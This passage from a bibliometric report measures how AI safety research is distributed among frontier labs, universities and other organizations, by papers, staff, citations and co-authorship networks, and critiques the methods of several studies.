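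The search found 80 papers, fewer than three a month from the three companies combined. A coding error had left some relevant papers out of the first version, and the researchers corrected it in September 2024. The corrected version still misses some of Google DeepMind's interpretability papers, because their titles contained none of the search terms and the company's website didn't link to them.

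Dividing the labs' 80 papers by the 519 safety papers that the conference survey found from 2022 to 2024 gives 15%, which probably overstates the labs' share of the field's papers. The 80 include papers that never appeared at a conference, while the 519 exclude all such papers. The two studies also define safety differently. Delaney and colleagues set out to compare the topics that companies work on, and they didn't count other organizations' papers.

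The papers' topics suggest that the labs' share varies by area. Of the 80 papers, 31 were about improving human feedback and 19 were about interpretability, most of them written by Anthropic. Only 10, or 13%, were about robustness. At the conferences, a third of the safety papers deal with adversarial robustness, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or safeguards. The categories don't match exactly, but the difference is large.

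One possible reason is that labs keep robustness work private. Delaney and colleagues suggest that such work is especially likely to stay unpublished because it could help attackers. Another is that robustness research is easier for outsiders, who can often attack a released model without access to its internals. If the first reason matters most, the labs' real share of robustness research is higher than their published share.

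*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a count published in January 2026, measured the fraction of each lab's published research that is about safety, rather than the lab's share of all safety research. The two can move in opposite directions. If a lab doubles its safety output and triples its other research, safety becomes a smaller part of its work, even though the lab's share of all safety research may have grown.

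The count covered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications page. A language model, Gemini Flash 3, estimated from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, and the author fitted a trend for each company. The share of output about safety rose at OpenAI and seemed to rise slightly at Google DeepMind. It fell steadily at Anthropic, which the author called the biggest surprise in the data.

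But the count included Anthropic's main research page and missed its separate alignment blog. A reader used Claude to list items found only on that blog and got 15 examples, including work on auditing models and on detecting lies. Adding them would increase Anthropic's total by about a sixth, and nearly all would count as safety items. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) includes several of them among that year's outputs, so at least some of the missing items date from the period when Anthropic's safety share appeared to fall. The decline could therefore be much smaller than it looks, or not exist at all.

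The rest of the data has problems too. Labs publish little of the research that makes their best models more capable, so safety can look like a larger part of their work than it is. Google DeepMind also publishes many scientific papers unrelated to language models, which lowers its figure compared with the other two. The author acknowledged that a blog post and an entry in a list of papers are quite different, and thought Anthropic's product teams might simply have become more vocal.

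Including web publications also changes the order of the labs. Arb Research reviewed papers and blog posts from 2025 and lists 21 outputs for Anthropic, 14 for Google DeepMind and 13 for OpenAI. These are selections, so the numbers are not precise measures of output. But Anthropic ranks first here and third at the conferences, which is consistent with its publishing much of its safety work on its own websites. Counting only papers also undercounts OpenAI's work, because much of its public safety work now appears in system cards, the long documents that accompany its new models, according to Arb Research.

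### Do the largest employers write the most papers?

A count of staff doesn't depend on where people publish. The first version of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted 645 full-time equivalents (with part-time jobs counted as fractions of full-time ones) at 70 technical organizations. After a reader noticed that one organization was listed twice, the author reduced the total to 629, including 604 at organizations that are still active. A separate list of organizations working on policy, governance and advocacy adds 500 full-time-equivalent staff, but few of them would write papers for a machine-learning conference.

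The largest technical employers are the UK AI Security Institute with 50 people, Anthropic with 40 and METR with 31. Together they have 20% of the active staff. The HHI is about 0.032, the value for 31 organizations of equal size, and the Gini coefficient is 0.50. Technical staff are thus spread over many organizations, though these differ a lot in size. Of the 66 active organizations in the table, 38 have five people or fewer.

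None of these three employers is among the top three by papers led. The UK AI Security Institute has 8% of the staff and METR has 5%, but if either was on the survey's list, it led at most 42 papers, or 2% of the total. Both evaluate models, and much of that work appears in reports rather than papers. MATS has only 20 staff in the dataset, but its total includes papers by its fellows, who are much more numerous.

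For the three labs, the comparison depends on which papers are in the denominator:

| Lab | Share of technical staff | Share of all safety papers | Share of linked papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 5% | 5% | 18% |
| OpenAI | 2% | 3% | 12% |
| Anthropic | 7% | 2% | 9% |
| All three | 14% | at most 10% | at most 39% |

The last column is the fairer comparison with staff, because the headcount dataset, like the survey's list, leaves out most researchers who work on safety outside safety organizations. Mila, for example, isn't in the dataset. On that comparison, the labs' share of papers is larger than their share of staff, partly because the paper shares count any affiliation, so a lab gets full credit for a paper with a single co-author there.

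OpenAI has about five conference papers for each of its staff members in the dataset, Google DeepMind has between three and four, and Anthropic has just over one. These ratios don't measure productivity, because the papers go back to 2019 while the staff numbers are for 2025, so papers by people who have since left still count. Anthropic's low ratio is also consistent with its practice of publishing on its own websites.

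The staff numbers for the labs are probably too low as well. The author looked at team pages, LinkedIn and publications, then made an "intuitive guess" for each organization. He counted only teams that work full-time on safety or interpretability, and acknowledged that he might have underestimated Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, compared with 30 in the dataset.

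OpenAI's figure looks particularly low. The company had about 3,000 employees in 2025, so the 15 safety staff in the dataset would be half a percent of the total. Arb Research estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large AI companies, so OpenAI could have many more than 15. If all three labs had three times as many safety staff as the dataset lists, their share would be 33% instead of 14%.

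AI companies' share of technical safety staff would be higher still if the count included everyone who adjusts a model's behavior after its initial training. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people across the industry do this work "in some sense". Adding 500 people to the dataset would put about half of all technical safety staff at AI companies. Much of their work also makes the products more useful, so whether to count them depends on the same disputed boundary between safety and product work that makes papers on alignment training hard to classify.

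## The share of citations that goes to frontier labs

Counting papers gives the same weight to a paper that hundreds of researchers use as to one that nobody reads. Citation counts partly correct for this by showing which papers later authors thought worth mentioning. Strauss and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of labs and universities by safety citations, and found the frontier labs well ahead.

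Their study covers five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). They used OpenAlex to collect the institutions' papers from January 2020 to March 2025 whose titles or abstracts contain terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". They added papers and research posts from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI, for a total of 9,439 papers on generative AI.

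To find the safety papers, the study first kept papers that use words such as "risk", "bias" or "evaluation", about half of the total. An OpenAI model then checked these and accepted 1,178. The study's "safety and reliability" category includes privacy, social bias and public policy as well as alignment, so it is broader than the conference survey's. The citation counts come mainly from Google Scholar, and the study divides them among institutions by fractional counting.

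### Fewer safety papers, more citations

Anthropic has the most safety citations of the eleven institutions, followed by OpenAI and then Google DeepMind, which here includes the rest of Google. Each of the three has more than any of the six universities. The number of papers doesn't explain this lead. After fractional counting, the five companies wrote 255 safety papers (37% of the total) and the universities wrote 438. Google DeepMind is the only company with more safety papers than every university.

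Fractional counting slightly raises the companies' share here. Without it, the companies have 383 safety papers and the universities have 795, so the companies have 33% of the total. Fractional counting reduces the universities' credit more because more of their co-authors work outside the eleven institutions.

The 383 and the 795 add up to exactly 1,178, so papers with authors from both groups can't be included in both counts unless the total counts them twice. The same is true of the full set of 9,439 papers. Strauss and colleagues report "surprisingly little co-authorship" between companies and universities, but that may be partly an artifact if removing duplicate titles left each joint paper in only one of the groups.

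### A worked example from all generative AI

Strauss and colleagues show safety citations only in a chart, but they give exact citation totals for generative AI research as a whole. The shares below are based on those totals, so they cover all generative AI papers, only 14% of which are about safety.

| Institution | Papers (share) | Citations (share) | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 (19%) | 69,453 (35%) | 72 |
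| Stanford | 828 (16%) | 19,701 (10%) | 24 |
| OpenAI | 64 (1%) | 17,709 (9%) | 278 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 (17%) | 17,030 (9%) | 19 |
| University of Washington | 433 (8%) | 13,010 (7%) | 30 |
| Meta | 64 (1%) | 12,584 (6%) | 196 |
| MIT | 607 (12%) | 12,276 (6%) | 20 |
| Microsoft | 369 (7%) | 11,973 (6%) | 32 |
| UC Berkeley | 421 (8%) | 9,705 (5%) | 23 |
| Anthropic | 62 (1%) | 8,127 (4%) | 131 |
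| New York University | 411 (8%) | 7,136 (4%) | 17 |

The companies have 30% of the papers and 60% of the citations. Their average paper has 78 citations, compared with 22 for the average university paper. The three frontier labs alone have 21% of the papers and 48% of the citations.

Measured by HHI, citations are more concentrated (0.17) than papers (0.13) across the eleven institutions. Eleven equal institutions would have an HHI of 0.09. The difference between citations and papers comes entirely from Google DeepMind, which has 35% of all the citations. Among the other ten institutions, the HHI is 0.15 for papers and 0.11 for citations, close to the minimum of 0.10. The Gini coefficient for all eleven is also slightly lower for citations (0.36) than for papers (0.38).

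This happens because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have very few papers but a middling number of citations, so counting citations brings them closer to the other institutions. An index calculated over individual institutions can therefore fall even when companies as a group have a much larger share of citations than of papers. Even without Google DeepMind, the remaining four companies have 14% of the papers and 39% of the citations.

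These results don't carry over to safety research, where the labs rank differently. Anthropic is first in safety citations but tenth of the eleven labs in citations for all generative AI. Google DeepMind, which dominates the worked example, has 69,453 citations. Less than 12% of these are for safety research, because Google DeepMind has fewer safety citations than Anthropic, which has only 8,127 citations in total.

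### One missing paper

The 2022 InstructGPT paper, whose authors were all at OpenAI, describes how to train a language model to follow instructions with human feedback. It had about 13,000 citations when Strauss and colleagues did their count, but their dataset contains only an earlier version, without a citation count. They acknowledge the omission in a footnote.

Adding the paper would increase OpenAI's citations for generative AI by 73%, to about 30,700. The companies' share would rise only from 60% to 63%, and the HHI would fall slightly, to 0.16, because OpenAI would narrow the gap with Google DeepMind, which has far more citations.

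The effect on the safety results would be much greater. The labels on the chart of safety citations add up to about 29,500. Categories with fewer than 150 citations aren't labeled, and they could bring the total to 37,600 at most. InstructGPT's 13,000 citations would therefore add at least a third to the safety citations of all eleven institutions combined. They also exceed Anthropic's overall total, so this one paper would move OpenAI from second place to first.

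Whether InstructGPT counts as safety research depends on where a study draws the disputed line between safety and product work. Strauss and colleagues treat it as applied alignment research and name it among the papers that made OpenAI and Anthropic prominent. A narrower definition might exclude it, and this choice alone could make the labs' share of safety citations differ greatly between two reasonable studies.

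Citation counts are missing for 43 papers in the dataset, fewer than one in two hundred. A few papers have so many of the citations that even a gap this small could matter, so researchers need to check the most famous papers by hand.

Strauss and colleagues also collected papers differently for different institutions. OpenAlex contained no papers from Anthropic, and ETO's *Anthropic*, a page in its tracker of AI companies, lists only nine AI research articles by the company up to 2024, so they were right to look elsewhere. But they counted all the research on Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites as generative AI, while everyone else's papers had to contain one of the search terms. They did not collect papers from Meta's website, and they think they probably underestimate the companies' impact as a result. Their total of 64 papers for Meta does look too low. ETO's Research Almanac has 124 Meta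 articles on safety alone, although it counts each in full.

### Beyond the eleven institutions

Strauss and colleagues conclude that research on AI governance (by which they mean safety and reliability) is "highly concentrated" within a handful of companies. Their data cannot establish this for the whole field. They chose the eleven institutions in advance and, in the version *IEEE Access* published in 2026, call them the most influential. The totals leave out every other university, all nonprofits and government institutes, and all institutions outside the United States except the companies' own offices abroad. The companies' share of citations within this group is therefore weak evidence of their share of all citations.

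ETO's *Research Almanac*, which CSET's data team last updated in August 2026, has newer citation counts. They cover safety articles from 2019 to 2024 that ETO selected regardless of who wrote them. The table shows these counts alongside those from Strauss and colleagues for the seven institutions that appear in both. The two studies cover different years and subjects, so the useful comparison is between institutions in the same column.

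| Institution | Citations per paper, generative AI (Strauss and colleagues) | Safety articles (ETO) | Citations per safety article (ETO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 72 | 363 | 200 |
| Microsoft | 32 | 326 | 100 |
| Meta | 196 | 124 | 71 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 19 | 646 | 90 |
| UC Berkeley | 23 | 412 | 84 |
| MIT | 20 | 452 | 74 |
| Stanford | 24 | 445 | 71 |

ETO's data support part of the original finding. Google's safety articles have about 72,400 citations, more than Carnegie Mellon's 58,300, even though Carnegie Mellon published nearly twice as many articles. But the companies' advantage is smaller than in the worked example. In ETO's data, the three companies have 29% of the seven institutions' safety articles and 42% of the citations to those articles. For generative AI, the figures are 34% and 62%.

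ETO's data also suggest that Google has a citation advantage that companies in general do not. The other nine companies in ETO's top ten average 71 citations per safety article, almost the same as the average of 66 for the eight academic institutions among the ten largest producers. Microsoft averages somewhat more than the leading universities, while IBM, Amazon and Nvidia average less than most of the American ones.

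Google's citations are also very unevenly spread across its articles. A third of its safety articles, 119 in all, rank in the most-cited tenth for their year, and they received 89% of its citations. At each of the four universities in the table, articles in the most-cited tenth received between 72% and 79% of the university's citations.

The Almanac implies about 56,000 safety articles, and in the previous edition ETO put the average at 28 citations each, against 16 for AI articles in general. If that average still holds, the field has about 1.6 million citations, and by this rough estimate articles with Google authors have just under 5% of them. Whatever the current average, Google's share can't exceed 13%, because articles with American authors have 569,000 citations and the whole field must have at least that many.

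The three labs together probably have less than a tenth of citations. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from ETO's top ten companies, so they can have at most 76 articles each, the number for the company in tenth place. If both had 76, with 278 citations apiece, the three labs' combined share would be about 7%. These figures leave out most of Anthropic's work and depend on a definition that includes much research unrelated to frontier models.

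The share would be higher in a narrower field. Let p be the labs' share of the papers, and let r be the number of times as many citations their average paper has as everyone else's. Their share of citations is then

pr / (pr + 1 − p)

The labs took part in at most about 10% of the safety papers at the three big conferences, and fractional counting might reduce that to 5%. The ratio of labs' citations per paper to others', r, is about 4 in the worked example, which compares the three labs with elite universities, and about 7 in ETO's data, which compare Google with everyone else. These values put the labs' share of citations between 17% and 44%. To reach half, the labs would need the full 10% of the papers and nine times as many citations per paper as everyone else.

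### How to calculate the missing figure

No one has published all three labs' share of safety citations in a set of papers chosen by content. Someone could calculate it, starting with either the OpenAlex articles that CSET's classifier flags or the conference survey's 2,328 papers.

For each paper, let c be the citations it received within two years of publication, m the average of c for papers from the same year, and f the fraction of its authors who work at frontier labs. Then

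Labs' share = (sum of f × c/m) / (sum of c/m)

where both sums run over every paper in the corpus, including papers by organizations that nobody has heard of. Using a fixed period and dividing by the year's average prevents older papers from counting more just because they have had longer to collect citations.

Missing affiliations are the main practical difficulty. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) used OpenAlex to look up the institutions behind the references in 17,783 papers. Some records listed no institution, so the study searched by hand for the institutions of papers that came up repeatedly. The same approach would work well here, because a few hundred papers probably receive most of the citations. For the rest, a researcher could calculate the share twice, first assuming that the labs wrote all the papers without affiliations and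 then assuming that they wrote none.

The count would also have to include web publications by labs, nonprofits and government institutes, or it would repeat the bias of the existing databases. Recalculating the share without the ten most-cited papers would be useful too. If it fell from 40% to 20%, for example, the labs' position would depend on a few famous results rather than a generally more influential body of work.

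A second version could count only citations from other safety papers and exclude labs' citations of their own work. Google Scholar counts citations from any field, so a doctor who cites InstructGPT in a chatbot study adds as much to OpenAI's total as an alignment researcher does. The narrower count would be more informative about who steers safety research.

### Why the labs' papers collect more citations

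The labs may simply work on more popular topics. Most of the companies' lead in safety citations comes from alignment and from testing and evaluation, while ethics and bias are more prominent in the universities' citations. Strauss and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression, which estimates the probability P that a paper is among the 1% most cited:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β(topic) + γ(group) + δ(topic, group)

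The topic is either one of eight kinds of safety research or "not safety", and the group is either company or university. The last term lets the companies' advantage vary by topic. The reported probability is below 1–2% for university papers and up to about 9% for company papers.

The 9% must come from particular safety topics, because it is too high to be an average for all company papers. If the top 1% refers to the study's own dataset, it contains about 94 papers. Companies have 2,540 papers before fractional counting, so even if they had written all 94, only 3.7% of their papers would be in the top 1%. The eight safety topics include 383 company papers, or about 48 per topic, and 9% of 48 is roughly four papers.

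The regression has a separate term for every combination of topic and group, so it just reproduces the proportion of top papers in each combination. It compares papers on the same broad topic but doesn't adjust for their age, number of authors, place of publication or particular institution. It also treats missing citation counts as zero.

Another comparison also suggests that topic is only part of the explanation. Strauss and colleagues searched all the generative AI papers for words related to eight areas of risk or application. Dividing citations by papers gives the following averages:

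| Area | University papers | Citations per paper | Company papers | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 17 | 9 | 138 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 26 | 8 | 69 |
| Finance | 36 | 48 | 9 | 194 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 10 | 24 | 40 |
| Behavior, such as persuasion | 16 | 12 | 6 | 97 |
| Commercial uses | 16 | 17 | 5 | 8 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 15 | 7 | 17 |
| Copyright | 3 | 14 | 2 | 10 |

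Company papers have at least two and a half times as many citations as university papers in five of the areas, about as many on disclosure, and fewer on commercial uses and copyright. A single famous paper could explain the difference in most areas, though perhaps not in accuracy, where the companies have 24 papers. Many of the papers are also not about safety. Still, the labs' lead often persists within an area, which suggests that it doesn't come only from choosing popular topics.

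Timing could explain some of the labs' lead. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, more than most other institutions' did, so its papers may be older on average and have had more time to collect citations. That wouldn't help explain Anthropic's lead in safety, since the company was founded only in 2021. Labs may also withhold weaker or commercially sensitive results, whereas universities publish the work of many students who need papers. That selectivity wouldn't explain the three labs' lead in total citations, because withholding papers can raise only a lab's average per paper.

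Access to models and computing power is a more promising explanation. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares $1.5 billion in American federal funding for non-defense academic AI research with a similar amount that Google spent on DeepMind alone. It adds that current advances rely on computing power and private data that universities can't get on comparable terms. Researchers at a lab can change how a frontier model is trained and report the result, and outsiders who discuss that result have no equivalent paper to cite. This fits the labs' strength in alignment, much of which involves training.

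Money alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a company's papers highly cited. Microsoft averages 32 citations per paper on generative AI, hardly more than the University of Washington's 30. In ETO's data, the safety articles of Meta, Amazon and Nvidia have no more citations than those of leading universities. These companies publish on many subjects, so their averages may hide a few teams that are cited as often as the frontier labs. If access matters, it is probably access to the particular models that other researchers want to understand.

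That makes it hard to separate the effect of access from the effect of the products' fame. Researchers often cite a paper because they use the model or method it describes, and at least some of InstructGPT's 13,000 citations come from this. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards and product announcements, which removes the most obvious cases. They also credit applied alignment research with helping to make the companies' products prominent, so the research adds to the fame that brings it citations. Comparing a paper's citations just before and after a major product launch would show how much the product adds.

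The labs' papers may also be better. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) describes a study in which 25% of AI researchers at five leading academic institutions moved to industry. If companies tend to hire the strongest of them, the companies' papers would collect more citations even without better equipment. But a citation count is a poor measure of originality. Strauss and colleagues note that universities often establish the basic concepts that companies then apply and refine. The AI Disclosures Project's summary of their study, *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), adds that the study doesn't separate fundamental from applied research. A lab gets credit for a university's discovery if later authors cite the well-known application instead of the original idea.

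Cumulative advantage could enlarge any of these differences. A reader facing a hundred new papers may open the one from Anthropic first. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* also found that papers funded by large technology companies are more insular, meaning that they draw more on work from their own circle. If frontier labs do the same in safety research, some of their citations come from one another. None of the data on safety citations can be used to test this, because they contain only totals.

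A better test would be to compare citations of researchers' papers before and after they moved from a university to a lab, within the same topic and over the same number of years after publication. If citations barely changed, the labs' lead would mostly reflect whom they hire. If they rose sharply, the lab itself must contribute something. The comparison could then be limited to papers that anyone could have written, using public models and little computing power. Access to private models or more computing power would hardly explain a rise in those citations, which would suggest that the lab's name attracts them.

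## How work is spread among authors, and who connects them

Counting organizations does not show how much the field depends on particular people. A few people might write most of the papers, connect groups that otherwise have little contact, or decide what everyone else works on. Any of these can be true without the others. Someone may publish constantly with the same two colleagues without connecting different groups, and a program director who never writes a paper may choose the topics of a hundred people who do.

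Two studies have mapped who writes papers with whom in AI safety. Both test whether a few people connect the field's groups, which are universities and companies in one study and AI safety and AI ethics in the other. Neither reports how many of the papers the most prolific authors wrote, and neither tests who sets the agenda.

### How a co-authorship network works

In a co-authorship network, each author is a node, and a tie joins two authors who have written a paper together. A paper with four authors creates six ties, one for each pair. In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, Newman built such networks using physics, biomedical and computer science papers from 1995 to 1999.

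The simplest measure of an author's position is degree, the number of direct co-authors. Publishing many papers doesn't guarantee a high degree. Newman gives the example of the mathematician Lucien Godeaux, who published 644 papers, 643 of them alone. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Arabic Natural Language Processing Research* (2026) likewise finds that the author with the highest degree is not the most productive.

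Betweenness centrality measures how often an author lies on the shortest paths between other authors. For an author v, it is a sum over all pairs of other authors s and t:

Betweenness of v = sum of (shortest paths from s to t through v) / (all shortest paths from s to t)

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have written ten papers together at a company, and Dev, Eva and Finn have written ten together at a university. Gita has written only two papers, one with Carla and one with Dev. All nine shortest paths between a company author and a university author go through Gita, so her betweenness is 9. Carla and Dev have 8 each. Ana, Ben, Eva and Finn have 0, although each has written five times as many papers as Gita.

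An author with only one paper always has a betweenness of 0 because their co-authors are all linked directly to one another, so the shortest path between any two of them never runs through that author.

Eigenvector centrality gives authors a high score if they have strong ties to others with high scores. If wᵢⱼ is the strength of the tie between i and j, the scores x satisfy

xᵢ = (1/λ) × (sum of wᵢⱼxⱼ over all j)

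where λ is a constant, the largest eigenvalue of the table of tie strengths. A computer can find the scores by giving everyone a 1, replacing each score with the weighted sum of the neighbors' scores, rescaling, and repeating until the scores settle. If the number of joint papers sets the strength of each tie in the example, Gita's score is about a tenth of anyone else's. She is first by betweenness and last by eigenvector centrality, so a claim that someone is "central" means little without the name of the measure.

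In Newman's condensed-matter physics network, Giorgio Parisi has the most papers (116) but isn't in the top ten by number of co-authors or by betweenness. In high-energy theory, one physicist leads in both papers and betweenness.

Shared names can also create false connectors. Newman warned that a computer counts two scientists with the same name as one person. If the two work in different areas, that combined person seems to link them. The fifth-highest betweenness in his condensed-matter network belongs to "Wang, X.", which could easily be several people.

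### A hand-picked canon

Anna Thieser and a colleague, both doctoral students in social science, mapped 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, chosen to represent what people in the field regard as its canon. They started with landmark papers, then followed social media, safety forums and the publications of prominent researchers. They checked their selection against four reading lists, including a Harvard syllabus and the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks. The papers have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions.

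In their network of individuals, a paper with n authors adds a tie of strength 1/√(n − 1) between each pair. The pair on a two-author paper get a tie of strength 1, while any two authors on a ten-author paper get 1/3. They call this Newman's weighting, but Newman's formula divides by n − 1 without the square root, so each author's ties on a paper add up to 1. With the square root, they add up to √(n − 1), or 3 for a ten-author paper. Large teams therefore count for more here than in Newman's version, but for less than if all ties had equal strength.

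This choice matters because the canon's papers have long author lists. The 200 papers have 1,815 different authors, so they average at least nine authors each. Newman found an average of nine in high-energy physics, which was known for its huge experimental teams, and between two and four in his other databases.

The strength of a tie between two institutions depends on how many authors each has on a paper. If they have *a* and *b* authors, the strength is ln(1 + *ab*). Five authors from each give 3.3, nine from one and one from the other give 2.3, and one from each gives 0.7. The logarithm grows slowly, so an institution gains more from having many partners than from working intensively with one.

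#### One connected community?

Over 95% of the authors belong to a single component, meaning a chain of co-authors links any two of them. The students take this to indicate a densely connected community. In Newman's networks, the largest component held from 57% of authors in computer science to 93% in biomedicine, so the canon is slightly above that range.

A single component can still be sparse, because one shared author is enough to join two papers. With nine or more people on each paper, such overlaps are likely. The selection method makes them more likely, because searching the publications of prominent researchers brings in papers that share authors. A random sample of safety papers would very probably be more fragmented.

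The students also found separate clusters of academic and company authors, linked by a small group of people. Authors who listed different affiliations on different papers make up less than 10% of all authors but more than 60% of those above the 75th percentile of betweenness. Most of them changed employers mid-career, rather than publishing first as graduate students and then moving to a company or nonprofit. Academics are also overrepresented among the authors with the highest betweenness.

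The two percentages can both be right only if no more than about 300 authors, or 17%, are above the 75th percentile for betweenness. A full quarter would be about 450 people, at least 270 of them with several affiliations, but the whole network has at most 181 such people. Fewer than a quarter can be above the threshold if many authors are tied at exactly that value, which is almost certainly zero. At least five in six of the canon's authors would then have zero betweenness, most of them probably because they wrote only one of the 200 papers.

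This weakens the comparison between 10% and 60%. An author needs at least two papers in the corpus to have different affiliations on different papers or to have any betweenness. One-paper authors therefore can't be in either group, but they make up most of the population behind the 10%. A fairer comparison would check whether, among authors with the same number of papers, those who had changed employers had higher betweenness. They probably would, since someone who publishes first from a university and then from a company is likely to have co-authors at both, but the difference would be smaller.

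#### Are the labs insular?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the three institutions with the most papers in the canon, but they rank well below elite universities in eigenvector centrality. The students conclude that the labs are surprisingly insular.

A paper written entirely within one lab adds to that lab's paper count but creates no tie to another institution, so insularity would produce this result. A lab could also score low because its partners are poorly connected, or because universities work with one another so much that their cluster dominates the scores. The share of each lab's papers that have an outside co-author would measure insularity more directly. Other organizations led most of Google DeepMind's safety papers in the conference survey, so most of those papers were collaborations. The canon may contain more of the long papers that labs write by themselves.

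The students also report an assortativity of 0.087 for the institutional network. Assortativity compares the number of ties within groups with the number expected by chance. It is 0 when the two are equal and 1 when every tie is within a group. If the groups are types of institution, as the students' discussion implies, universities, companies and nonprofits work together almost as much as they would by chance. That is hard to reconcile with labs being very insular, unless their few outside ties are mostly with other types of institution.

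#### What readers objected to

Readers' main objection was that 200 papers are too few. One pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers and named several other fellowship programs that publish lists of their work. He expected these lists to yield 400 to 500 papers, many missing from the canon. Another suggested checking whether the results changed with a much larger corpus and a lower bar for quality and relevance. The students agreed that this check was important and said they planned to do it eventually. They had avoided keyword searches because they feared these would distort the results in such a fragmented field.

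The fellowship programs also affect which organizations look central. Suppose two MATS fellows, one from Oxford and one from MIT, write a paper with a mentor from Anthropic. If the fellows list their universities, the paper ties Oxford, MIT and Anthropic to one another, even if neither university took part in the project. If they list MATS instead, the paper ties only MATS and Anthropic. Relabeling such papers would make the universities look less central and the program more so. The students accepted that the universities' lead might be an artifact of how fellows list their affiliations, and said they would check how many authors with several affiliations were mentors or had other links to fellowships.

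A third reader recommended also studying citations and noted that one paper in the canon, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had about 5,000 citations. Thieser replied that they had seriously considered this. She thought it would be hard to adjust for a paper's age in a fast-moving field of posts and preprints, and that citations are more ambiguous than co-authorship. She added that their subject was the structure of collaboration "rather than influence".

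She also wanted a comparison case, either research on making AI more capable or an unrelated technology with ties to industry, such as blockchain mechanism design. Without one, it's unclear whether AI safety depends more on people who move between sectors than any other part of computer science does.

The network seems to have become part of a larger project. In March 2025, Thieser and the sociologist Gil Eyal gave a talk, announced in Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025), in which they used 168 job postings to argue that AI safety is a "trading zone" between academia, industry, government and nonprofits. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* (2026), a conference abstract with almost the same title, combines job advertisements with a collaboration network and an analysis of safety experiments. It repeats the finding that people with mixed credentials link universities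 and companies, but gives no new figures. It also describes the corpus as "purposive", meaning chosen by judgment, so the objections about selection still apply.

### The boundary between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied a different boundary, the one between AI safety and AI ethics, using a far larger corpus. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to check the 11,831 papers that matched, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

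The keywords also determined each paper's label. A paper that matched only safety keywords counts as pure safety, one that matched only ethics keywords counts as pure ethics, and the rest are mixed. Authors are labeled the same way, based on all their papers together. The method is crude for papers near the boundary. For example, "interpretability" is a safety keyword and "transparency" is an ethics keyword, so an interpretability paper whose abstract mentions transparency would be mixed.

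For the network of authors, Roytburg and Miller kept only the 4,564 people with at least two papers, or 22%. They explain that the full network would be too sparse, and that the results would partly depend on how many one-paper authors each side had. The choice greatly changes the population:

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paper (16,126 authors) | 52% | 39% | 9% |
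| Two or more papers (4,564 authors) | 27% | 22% | 51% |

Authors with one paper are rarely mixed, because that paper would have to match both lists. About half of repeat authors have at least some work on each side, which doesn't look much like two separate communities.

Dropping the one-paper authors doesn't lengthen the shortest path between any two remaining authors, because none of those paths went through a one-paper author. But it makes each percentage a share of fewer people, so the top 5% of the reduced network is 228 people, or about 1% of all authors in the corpus.

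#### What 83% means

Roytburg and Miller measure homophily, the tendency to work with people like oneself, as the share of ties that join two authors from the same community, and find that it is 83.1%. Of the ties involving a safety author, 73.5% are with another safety author, and the equivalent share for ethics is 68.2%. They conclude that most collaborations are between people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics".

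Their own figures rule this out. For each tie between safety and ethics, the 73.5% implies 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 ties within safety, and the 68.2% implies 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 ties within ethics. Internal ties are then 4.92 out of 5.92, or 83.1%, exactly the published result. The calculation therefore has only two groups and no ties to a mixed category, although half of the authors in the network are mixed.

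Roytburg and Miller must have assigned the mixed authors to one side or the other, perhaps according to which keywords were more common in each author's papers. If they had left the mixed authors out, there would be no ties between the sides, and homophily would be 100%. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because its keywords would count toward both of their labels and make at least one of them mixed. The 83.1% therefore describes people who lean toward safety or ethics, many of whom have done some of both.

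The share of ties that fall within a side, 83.1%, is still well above chance. The two sides are similar in size, so about 51% of ties would fall within a side if authors chose co-authors without regard to side. The observed share corresponds to an assortativity of about 0.66, compared with 0.087 for types of institution in the canon study. The two networks aren't strictly comparable, but subject seems to separate safety researchers from others much more than type of employer does.

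But some of this separation is automatic, because co-authors share at least one paper, and its keywords count toward the same side for both of them. For an author with only two papers, one joint paper is half the evidence about which side that author belongs on.

Roytburg and Miller tested their results against 1,000 versions of each of two null models, artificial networks showing what to expect by chance. In one, they kept all the ties and shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. In the other, they kept each author's number of co-authors but rewired the ties at random. Observed homophily was significantly higher than in either model, but both models break the link between co-authors' labels and the papers they share. Shuffling the papers' labels and then recalculating the authors' labels would show how much homophily the shared papers create by themselves.

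#### Few connectors, but compared with what?

To study who connects the communities, Roytburg and Miller looked at the shortest paths between safety authors and ethics authors. They calculated how many of these paths go through the authors with the most co-authors. Their abstract attributes over 85% of bridging connections to "5% of papers", but the detailed results are about the top 5% of authors:

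| Share of safety–ethics paths | Observed | Labels shuffled | Ties rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Top 5%, after removing 100 authors | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
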